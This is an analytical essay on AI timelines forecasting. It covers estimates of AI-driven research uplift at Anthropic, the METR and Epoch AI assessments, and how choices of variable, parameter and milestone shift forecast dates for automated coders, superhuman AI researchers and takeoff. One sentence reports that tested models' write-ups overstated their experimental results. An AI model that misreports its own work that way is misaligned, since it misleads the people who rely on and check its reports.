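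Anthropic's position shifted quickly. In April it said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its research, and in August it described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

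### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A doubling of progress implies a much larger labour uplift, for the same reason that a threefold coding uplift shrank to 15% in the earlier example. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) works backwards from progress to labour uplift. Cotra is now at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

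Her first step separates algorithms from training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all of the extra progress:

speed-up of algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ algorithms' share of progress

If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they must now improve 3 times as fast for progress to double. If they provided two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole doubling. This step seems fairly safe. Epoch AI's figures suggest that compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, in which case algorithms must improve 2.7 times as fast.

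Cotra then accounts for the compute that experiments need by assuming that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If only labour speeds up, its uplift must be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a 2 to 3 times speed-up requires a 4 to 9 times uplift in labour.

The exponent of one half is a convenient guess. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Greenblatt's version, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. That lowers the range to between 3.5 and 7.4. A labour exponent of 0.4 would raise it to between 5.7 and 16.

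Tadepalli mainly objects to the assumption that experiment compute stayed on trend. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If compute rises above its old trend by the same factor as labour, a labour uplift of 2.5 is enough to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, because the two exponents add up to one. Tadepalli calculates that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration, instead of 80%.

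The table shows how much this matters, assuming that algorithms provided two thirds of earlier progress and that labour and compute have equal exponents.

| Overall speed-up due to faster research | Speed-up of algorithms | Labour uplift, experiment compute on trend | Labour uplift, experiment compute rising in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.05 | 4.2 | 2.05 |
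| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company's experiments use a separate share of its chips. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the incentive, without access to Anthropic's records. AI also arguably deserves some credit for compute that a company buys because AI has made its researchers more productive. But the difference between AI's contribution and that of compute matters for a forecast, because an AI model can be copied at once, while adding chips takes money and time.

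Cotra's last step raises the required labour uplift from 4–9 to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. She presents the 10 as very uncertain, and the calculation is sensitive to how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year but have been improving 2.5 times as fast for three months, which makes them 1.5 times better than they would have been. With returns to research (r) of 1 and experiment compute on trend, the required uplift rises from 6.3 to about 14. After six months at the faster pace, it would be about 32.

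An uplift of 32 is far above what even Anthropic's staff report. If algorithms have been improving that fast for half a year, something other than labour has probably contributed, and extra experiment compute is an obvious candidate. Cotra finds it encouraging that the 12 from the Slack polls is close to her 10. But METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and given how badly developers judged their own speed in 2025, the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

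Kokotajlo's rule that uplift minus one doubles every five months provides another check. If uplift was 2 in August and 10 in November, uplift minus one grew ninefold in three months, doubling about every month. Either the August estimate was much too low or the November one is too high. The 10 refers to all research labour, and coding uplift would normally be higher still. Starting the rule from 10 in November 2026 moves the forecast for the Automated Coder to April 2027, thirteen months earlier than before.

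### Seven dates for a superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues took the assessment to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive in the group. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up for the year, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz.

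They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in several ways.

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extrapolated at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
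| Anthropic's levels of research automation | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The research taste method is a simplified version of the full model. It assumes that AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at the recent rate. Allowing for uncertainty in the parameters changes the date it forecasts by two months.

Each extra point on the index has recently added more uplift than the one before, and the index method extends that pattern in a straight line. If the staff's account of their uplift is accurate, the method gives a date of December. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, the whole rise happened in the past twelve months, so it was steeper and the method gives July.

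Tom Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress can sustain its own acceleration, which no one has established. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to come before superintelligence.

Anthropic published a graph of how much of its research work AI does at each of several levels of independence. Extending the graph gives a date of late 2027, without allowing for any feedback. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, also extended the graph and expected Claude to be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

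Lifland and colleagues concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which matches top experts in nearly every field, would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The methods agree quite well, but they are far from independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and the ones that use staff reports share any bias in those reports. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic, but they also think an exponential may underestimate labour uplift.

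The earliest date, February 2027, depends on treating the 1.7 speed-up as known. If a forecaster put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 at 4%, and an assessment like METR's always detected one but also reported one in 15% of cases where there was none, a positive report should raise the 4% to about 22%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it should raise it to 45%. The model's few runs with a 1.7 speed-up would then deserve 22% or 45% of the weight rather than all of it.

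That argument assumes the 4% was reasonable, and it probably wasn't. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment. A forecaster who gives 4% to something that several sources then report should suspect the model as well as the reports. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with their model but reached no firm conclusion. If the model's structure is at fault, keeping only the runs that match the reports does not fix it.

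Also requiring that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May 2026 makes the model's dates later. Runs that reach 1.7 in November have typically climbed from a lower level in May, so this second condition selects runs in which the speed-up grows more slowly.

### Research without people

A company could use AI to double its pace of progress while people still chose every experiment. SAR requires AI to work without people, so a forecast of SAR also needs evidence about what AI can do alone.

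METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

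Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to match the gains from a method that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, achieved 15% and 2% of those gains with thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. Their write-ups made the results sound better than they were, which is a serious problem if nobody checks their work. Two newer models that already knew of the method also failed to match it fully.

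The test has limits too. It covers only one method, and Owen and Bye picked one that had worked. Most human projects don't produce anything as good, so an average researcher with the same budget might also have scored poorly. Companies have stronger models than the two Epoch AI tested.

Still, the result fits badly with the February 2027 date. In the model runs that produced that date, AI had typically matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. OpenAI, which can see its own unreleased models, is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target is later than all but one of the dates in the table, even though the system would work under human supervision and so be an easier milestone than SAR.

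## How far forecast dates move when only the variable changes

Cotra's 2020 forecast and the AI Futures Project's latest one differ in too many ways for their dates to show how much the choice of variable matters. A better test is to change only the variable, and a few forecasters have done this or something close to it.

### From calendar time to compute

METR's simple projection assumes the time horizon doubles every seven months, regardless of how much companies spend. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) keep the time horizon and METR's one-month threshold but base the extrapolation on compute instead of calendar time. This is the clearest case for the view that the choice of variable matters most.

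They start by assuming that a model's horizon depends only on its effective compute. It follows that:

horizon growth = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so a quantity that takes twice as long to double grows half as fast. γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

For algorithms they use the research production function from Davidson's model, with one change. The only research input is the compute that a company spends on experiments. As long as that compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing r times as fast, where r is the returns to research. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the company's research and development (R&D) compute, the equation becomes:

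horizon growth = γ × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. With r constant, γ must have been constant too. Whitfill et al. assume it will stay constant, which makes horizon growth proportional to compute growth. If compute grows half as fast, a seven-month doubling time for the horizon becomes fourteen months.

The constant γ can be checked using existing models. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so plotting their horizons against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

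A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups compared. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, an inefficient use of compute for the large ones. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

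The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, which at this slope requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, so algorithmic progress accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.5. That is close to earlier estimates, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

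This is decent evidence that training compute lengthens horizons in a regular way, at least across two families and four orders of magnitude. It doesn't test the other half of the derivation, which assumes that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. That assumption is why a compute slowdown delays the forecast so much.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and then holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

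| Milestone | Delay compared with the simple trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon, 80% success | 7 years |

Milestones that the old trend reaches before the slowdown are hardly delayed, but later ones are delayed by increasing amounts. On the old trend, the 80% horizon comes about 16 months after the 50% horizon, and the slowdown delays it by three more years. After 2028, progress that would have taken one year at the old pace therefore takes roughly three. The delays are longer if the line for Llama and Qwen flattens at the top. In a version of the model that allows for this, the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

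Whitfill and colleagues calibrated their method to the same history as the other method, so the two would have given the same dates if OpenAI had projected that its compute would stay on trend. Changing the variable let a compute slowdown affect the forecast, and the projected slowdown determined how far the dates moved.

### Whether compute is the only thing that matters

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their equation, so their model rules out a software-only singularity by assumption. They acknowledge this, and say the forecast holds only if compute is the main bottleneck, or only until self-sustaining software progress begins.

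The paper also adds human researchers to the calculation. If labour contributes two thirds of research input, based on an estimate for OpenAI, and staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The proportional rule therefore still holds approximately. But the calculation leaves out AI labour, which can grow far faster than human staff.

Leaving out AI labour matters more than it did in 2025, since METR now attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If that is right, the 2033 date, which assumes no AI labour, is too late. Tadepalli replies that extra experiment compute may explain more than half of the acceleration, in which case the omission is less serious.

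*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines another way software might depend on compute. Many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a design change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If training runs stopped growing, some of the gains companies are used to would stop too. Davidson accepts that this counts against a software-only singularity but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, so growth in training runs adds little to the measured gains. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

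The trend behind the 2029 date has also changed. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 hours to allow for some acceleration. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours. The interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, but by November METR had found that some models could complete a week's work and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

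A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. For OpenAI, R&D compute and the horizon had previously grown at nearly the same rate, so if the two were still strictly proportional, R&D compute would also have to grow about tenfold a year. If it grew more slowly, either the ratio would have changed or something besides compute would be speeding up progress.

At the new pace, the 50% horizon reaches one month in mid-2027 and the 80% horizon in early 2028. Both dates fall at or before the start of the slowdown that OpenAI projected, so tying the horizon to compute would hardly move them. The change in doubling time alone shrinks the effect of changing the variable from four and seven years to almost nothing. The effect would return for higher thresholds, such as the ten-year horizon that Lifland once required.

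### Three variables in one model

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, provides the best evidence against the variable's central role. It set the threshold for an Automated Coder in three ways, using the time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue.

Revenue was the newest of these. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead fitted a curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its score on the capabilities index. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 index points, or doubled every 4.5 points. Each forecaster then guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Because revenue depends on the index and not directly on the calendar, slower data centre construction delays the forecast date, and help from AI brings it forward.

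Revenue is an attractive variable because companies count it carefully, but its relation to ability is less clear. Readers of the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that a company can sell more of the same AI without getting closer to replacing its programmers, and that competition can push revenue down while models improve. The forecasters knew that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, and they allowed for this by judgement. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they used a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year because they expected a slowdown.

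The forecast date is fairly insensitive to the revenue threshold because revenue is growing so fast. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in the revenue that goes with an Automated Coder moves the date by only 15 months.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three variables gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. According to a reader who quoted the model's website, the uplift version had a median of October 2027. Kokotajlo wrote that the other methods gave "basically the same answer", which made him somewhat more confident. The final forecast of November 2027 combined all three, with a small adjustment for how accurate AI 2027 had been so far.

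The three forecasters disagreed with one another far more than Kokotajlo's three methods did.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters used the same model, variables and milestone, and had discussed the evidence with one another for months, but their median forecasts still span more than two years. These are their overall forecasts, so some of the gap comes from adjustments they made outside the model, such as Lifland's allowance for shortages of training data.

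### Why the agreement is weaker than it looks

Three independent methods that gave the same date would be impressive. Kokotajlo's methods share both a forecaster and most of a model.

Kokotajlo chose the inputs for each method, and most of them required judgement. The surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that uplift was doubling in less than the five months Kokotajlo chose, and revenue had been growing faster than the forecasters assumed. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 may unintentionally find inputs that lead to that date more reasonable. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that this could have happened. The forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing their inputs, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift rule before setting the uplift parameters. Kokotajlo says he guessed the parameters without working out the dates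 they implied. This guards against deliberate adjustment, but less well against the influence of a general sense of how close AI is.

The shared model is the bigger problem. All three methods estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The horizon and revenue methods extend a trend to a chosen threshold, while the uplift method uses the current growth of uplift to estimate how quickly AI will automate the remaining coding tasks. The same equations then determine when a company will have that compute, accounting for growth in its chips and staff and the speed-up from AI. A mistake in those equations would move all three dates together.

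Feedback shared by the three methods also brings their dates closer together. When growth speeds up, the threshold has less effect on the date, so the methods could give similar dates even if their estimates of the compute an Automated Coder requires differ widely.

In the model, an index score is effective compute on a logarithmic scale, calibrated to the current score of 161 and current growth of 15 points a year, so the index doesn't add an independent measurement either. Revenue that rises tenfold per 15 points is therefore also a function of effective compute.

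The August comparison shows that one forecaster can replace the variable that sets the threshold without moving the date much. It doesn't show what would happen if someone replaced effective compute itself, or if three people working independently each built a forecast from one variable.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) provides a somewhat more independent check. Its model leaves out the time horizon, although Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, also led the original time-horizon study. The model keeps effective compute and assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. People do the remaining tasks, which limits the overall speed of research. Kwa put the automated share at 25% to 50% in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2.

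Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He deliberately made it cautious by assuming that AI never automates all of the work and never becomes superhuman at choosing experiments. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the Automated Coder, made at about the same time, ranged from 2029 to 2032. The milestones differ, and Kwa borrowed much of the AI Futures Model's structure, so the similar dates aren't independent confirmation. But the forecast did not move by decades when Kwa removed the variable that had set the threshold.

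### New parameters for the same variable

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its forecast while still extrapolating the time horizon. Kokotajlo lowered the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend and newer models had continued it. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, and Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

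The two main changes are enough to explain the shift, although the group also switched to version 1.1 of METR's measurements, added three models and updated its estimate of current uplift. The next table uses the AI Futures Model's formula for the horizon, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 92% as much effective compute as the last. It starts from an 80% horizon of one hour, about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, and assumes that effective compute grows steadily.

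| Doubling time now | Horizon required | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 45 months |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 41 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 32 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 30 months |

If both waits start with the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the first ends in August 2029 and the last in May 2028, both close to Kokotajlo's actual medians. The faster doubling time accounts for about a year of the difference, and cutting the required horizon by two thirds accounts for less than four months.

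Other parameters move the date much further. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with an ordinary exponential in December 2025 and kept the other inputs the same, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). An exponential with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030. Kwa found that changing the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets could put the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2049.

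Assumptions about feedback can have a similar effect. With median inputs, the December model put the superhuman coder about five years later than AI 2027's time-horizon method had. Both extrapolate METR's horizon, so the gap doesn't come from the variable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two years to AI giving less help before it can automate coding, and about a year each to revising parameters, assuming slower growth in compute and staff, and including experiment compute.

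Tom Davidson's model is based on compute, the oldest of the variables. With the settings he chose in 2023, it gave 2040 for AI that could do all cognitive tasks (the median of his simulations was 2043). With newer figures for compute and algorithmic progress, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. That is close to the forecasts that use time horizons, although the model's threshold still comes from the brain, as in Cotra's report. Much of the apparent disagreement between compute forecasters and time-horizon forecasters therefore came from how recent their data was.

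### Two definitions in one survey

The choice of milestone can move a forecast date even more than the choice of parameters can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports two medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two dates are 69 years apart, and neither was extrapolated from a variable.

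Some of the 69-year gap is probably due to inconsistency in the answers rather than the change of milestone. Machines that outperform people at every task could also do every job, so full automation should be possible no later than such machines are. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But the survey asked when occupations would become fully automatable, and told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. People who picture every job disappearing seem to give later dates than people who picture a machine that is good at every task.

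According to the RAND review, the wording of a question shifts forecast dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, people answer differently when asked for the chance of an event by a given year than when asked for the year in which it becomes likely. Shifts this large suggest that the answers are closer to quick impressions than to forecasts.

The gap between milestones also depends on how fast the forecaster expects takeoff to be. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median dates for the Automated Coder, the superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI all fell within about 13 months of each other. The choice among these milestones hardly moves the forecast date for someone who expects AI to speed up its own development, but someone who doesn't expect this could put decades between them.

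Clearer definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work at the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Lifland and Kokotajlo are an example.

### The shifts side by side

| What changed | What stayed the same | Dates | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon grows with compute, not calendar time | One-month horizon, 50% success | 2029 to 2033 | 4 years later |
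| Horizon grows with compute, not calendar time | One-month horizon, 80% success | Not given | 7 years later |
| Horizon, uplift or revenue sets the threshold | Kokotajlo's judgement and the rest of the model | All near late 2027 | Close to zero |
| Forecaster | Model, variables and milestone | November 2027 to January 2030 | 2 years later |
| Doubling time and required horizon | Time horizon as the variable | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | About 1.5 years earlier |
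| Exponential curve, not superexponential | Kokotajlo's other inputs | 2029 to 2034 | 5 years later |
| How much easier each doubling gets | The rest of the AI Futures Model | 2028 to 2049 | 21 years |
| Newer data on compute and algorithms | Davidson's compute-based model | 2040 to about 2030 | About 10 years earlier |
| Definition of human-level AI | The same survey | 2047 to 2116 | 69 years later |

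The anchors in Cotra's report would add another large shift within one variable, because they gave dates 55 years apart.

Changing the variable moves forecast dates by up to seven years, while changing a parameter or the milestone moves them much further. That doesn't make the variable unimportant, because nobody chose the changes to be equal in size. Kokotajlo's April revision was an ordinary response to a few months of news, while the 21-year range comes from trying quite different values of a number that nobody can measure well.

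The same proportional change also moves a distant forecast by more years than a near one. The second survey definition makes the wait about four times as long, and changing the parameter that Kwa varied makes it roughly ten times as long. Switching to compute about doubles the wait for a one-month horizon at 50% success. Lifland's wait for an Automated Coder is nearly three times as long as Kokotajlo's, although in years this is one of the smaller shifts.

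### Where the variable ends and the parameters begin

The table treats the variable and the parameters as separate causes of a change in forecast date. This works for the doubling time in Kokotajlo's April revision but not for thresholds, because a threshold is defined in terms of the chosen variable. For example, a forecast of revenue can't use "one year of work at 80% success" as its threshold.

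One option for a forecaster who switches from horizons to revenue is to translate the old threshold into revenue. The date then can't change, because only the units differ. Suppose an Automated Coder needs an index score 30 points above today's. At 15 points a year, it arrives in two years. If revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points, the same requirement is a hundredfold rise in revenue, which also takes two years.

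The other option is to estimate the threshold and growth rate afresh for the new variable. A forecaster who keeps the hundredfold rise but expects revenue to grow only sixfold a year gets 31 months instead of 24. The extra seven months could be attributed either to the variable, since they appeared when the forecaster switched to revenue, or to the growth rate, since tenfold growth would have removed them.

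The same ambiguity affects the switch from calendar time to compute. The four-year delay comes from both making horizons depend on compute and projecting how much compute OpenAI will have. A forecast based on calendar time doesn't use that projection. Halstead noted in August 2026 that the AI Futures Project had not updated its own compute projections since December, and by then expected more investment than those projections assumed. If Whitfill and colleagues raised their compute projection to reflect more investment, the delay would shrink even though the variable stayed the same.

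Even a change to the curve can alter what a threshold means. Kokotajlo found that an exponential trend delayed the Automated Coder by five years, but he doubted that the required horizon should stay fixed. On the superexponential view, an AI that can handle very long tasks is close to handling tasks of any length. A forecaster who gives up that view also changes their interpretation of what a long horizon shows about ability, and may want a different threshold. Changing both the curve and the threshold might move the date by much less than five years.

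The choice of variable may have its largest effect on how uncertain the parameters are. Kwa dropped the time horizon on the grounds that it is too poorly defined to determine how quickly doublings get easier, while even rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates. The 21-year range comes from one parameter, which only forecasters who extrapolate horizons have to estimate. Changing one input at a time in Kokotajlo's uplift rule gave dates from September 2027 to May 2029, a range of 20 months.

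The narrower range is an advantage only if it contains the correct date. Restarting the rule from Cotra's November estimate of labour uplift gives April 2027, five months before the earliest date in that range.

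## Why the same progress looks gradual in one variable and sudden in another

Forecasters disagree about when takeoff will begin and how fast it will be. Part of this disagreement comes from which variable they plot, because the same progress can be a straight line in one and a sudden jump in another.

### One path in four variables

As an illustration, suppose that effective compute grows tenfold every ten months, which is within the range that Epoch AI's figures imply. Its logarithm, x, then rises in a straight line. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-curve in x:

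f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

AI can do half the tasks when x reaches x₀, and k sets the steepness. If people do the remaining tasks and the automated ones take no time, a project that used to take 100 days now takes 100 × (1 − f) days. Research uplift is therefore 1 ÷ (1 − f), which means that:

uplift − 1 = e^(k(x − x₀))

Since x rises steadily, uplift minus one grows exponentially. The example uses Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time for coding uplift. As AI goes from doing 10% of research tasks to doing 90%, uplift minus one rises from 1/9 to 9, which takes 6.3 doublings, or about 2.6 years.

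For economic output, suppose that AI research and similar computer work make up 5% of all work, and that automation of the other 95% follows the same S-curve 40 months later. People move to whatever tasks are left, so halving the human work that each product needs doubles output.

| Month | Effective compute | Research tasks automated | Research uplift | Output, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
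| 0 | 1 | 6% | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 20% | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 100 | 50% | 2 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 80% | 5 | 1.06 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 94% | 17 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 98% | 65 | 1.31 |
| 60 | 1,000,000 | 99.6% | 257 | 2.10 |

A plot of the logarithm of effective compute shows nothing unusual in any month. The number of automated tasks grows fastest around month 20. Between months 40 and 60, uplift rises from 17 to 257, and output, only 11% above its no-AI level at month 40, nearly doubles. But AI takes over fewer than 6% more of the tasks in those months, so someone counting only automated tasks might think that progress is petering out.

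The end of the path also depends on a detail that is almost invisible at the start. For coding tasks, the AI Futures Project sets the ceiling of the S-curve above 100%, because a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some tasks that people do better. In the example, raising the ceiling to 105% changes the share of tasks automated at month 10 from 20% to 21%. By month 40, it changes uplift from 17 to 85. AI takes over the last task in month 42, when the formula gives an infinite uplift. (Real uplift would stay finite, because automated tasks still take time and computing power.)

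### Feedback changes the speed itself

Changing the variable changes the shape of the curve but not the date on which AI can do a given task. Feedback, in which AI's abilities affect how fast effective compute grows, changes the date too. The example so far leaves out feedback, because effective compute grows at the same pace whatever AI can do. An exponential fitted to calendar time also leaves it out, because its doubling time never changes. A forecaster can fit a steeper curve, but then the acceleration comes from the choice of curve, not from anything AI does.

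Suppose that algorithms provide half the growth in effective compute, and that they improve in proportion to the square root of research uplift, as in Cotra's calculation.

| Research uplift | Month reached without feedback | Month reached with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 |
| 5 | 30 | 26 |
| 17 | 40 | 31 |
| 65 | 50 | 34 |
| 257 | 60 | 36 |

Feedback shortens the time to reach an uplift of 2 by only about a month. With feedback, going from 2 to 257 then takes 17 months instead of 40. Two forecasters could therefore agree on nearly all the data up to an uplift of 2 and still disagree by more than a factor of two about how fast uplift grows afterward.

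The feedback column overstates the speed of progress because it repeats a mistake from AI 2027's timelines model. It keeps software progress at double speed for as long as the uplift is 2, even though faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Lifland gives an extreme example on AXRP, where an AI with a millionfold uplift would make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their maximum efficiency.

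The effect can be large even far from that limit. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year because research input triples every year, with returns to research (r) of 1. AI then doubles research input once, and input keeps tripling every year from the higher level. Progress is at first twice as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast after six months and 1.2 times after a year.

### AI 2027's one-year takeoff

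*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long AI would take to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 scenario, and that the company gets no additional training compute. For each step, it estimates how long people would need without AI and how much AI would speed up the work. The table gives the median estimates.

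| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

If the speed-up grows by a constant percentage during the second step, people finish its 19 years of work in under four months, working about 64 times as fast on average. The three medians add up to nine months, but the median for the whole path is about a year because each step has a long tail of slow outcomes. That puts superintelligence in April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100.

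Dividing the human-only time estimate by the speed-up is valid here, although it was a mistake in the timelines model. As Lifland points out on AXRP, the forecast compares people with and without AI at the same stage of progress, so the human-only estimate already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The hard part is making that estimate.

The 19 years, for example, come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption that it takes 10 years of research effort to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best. Total effort therefore grows 1.5-fold across that gap. A SIAR is ahead of the best researcher by twice the gap, so effort has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to about 34. If matching the best researcher took 10 more years instead of 5, the 19 years would become 60, and the step would take 11 months of calendar time. For the last step, the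 80% range for people alone runs from 2.4 years to a million, so it hardly constrains the forecast.

The speed-ups are also uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways a SAR could help and multiplied their effects, which gave a speed-up of 417. They thought this was too high, and then tried two methods based on surveys.

The first estimate starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have no extra chips, so they have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers thought they would work at a median of 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading AI companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making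 them all as good as the best, then lowered the result to 26 because copies of one AI share its blind spots.

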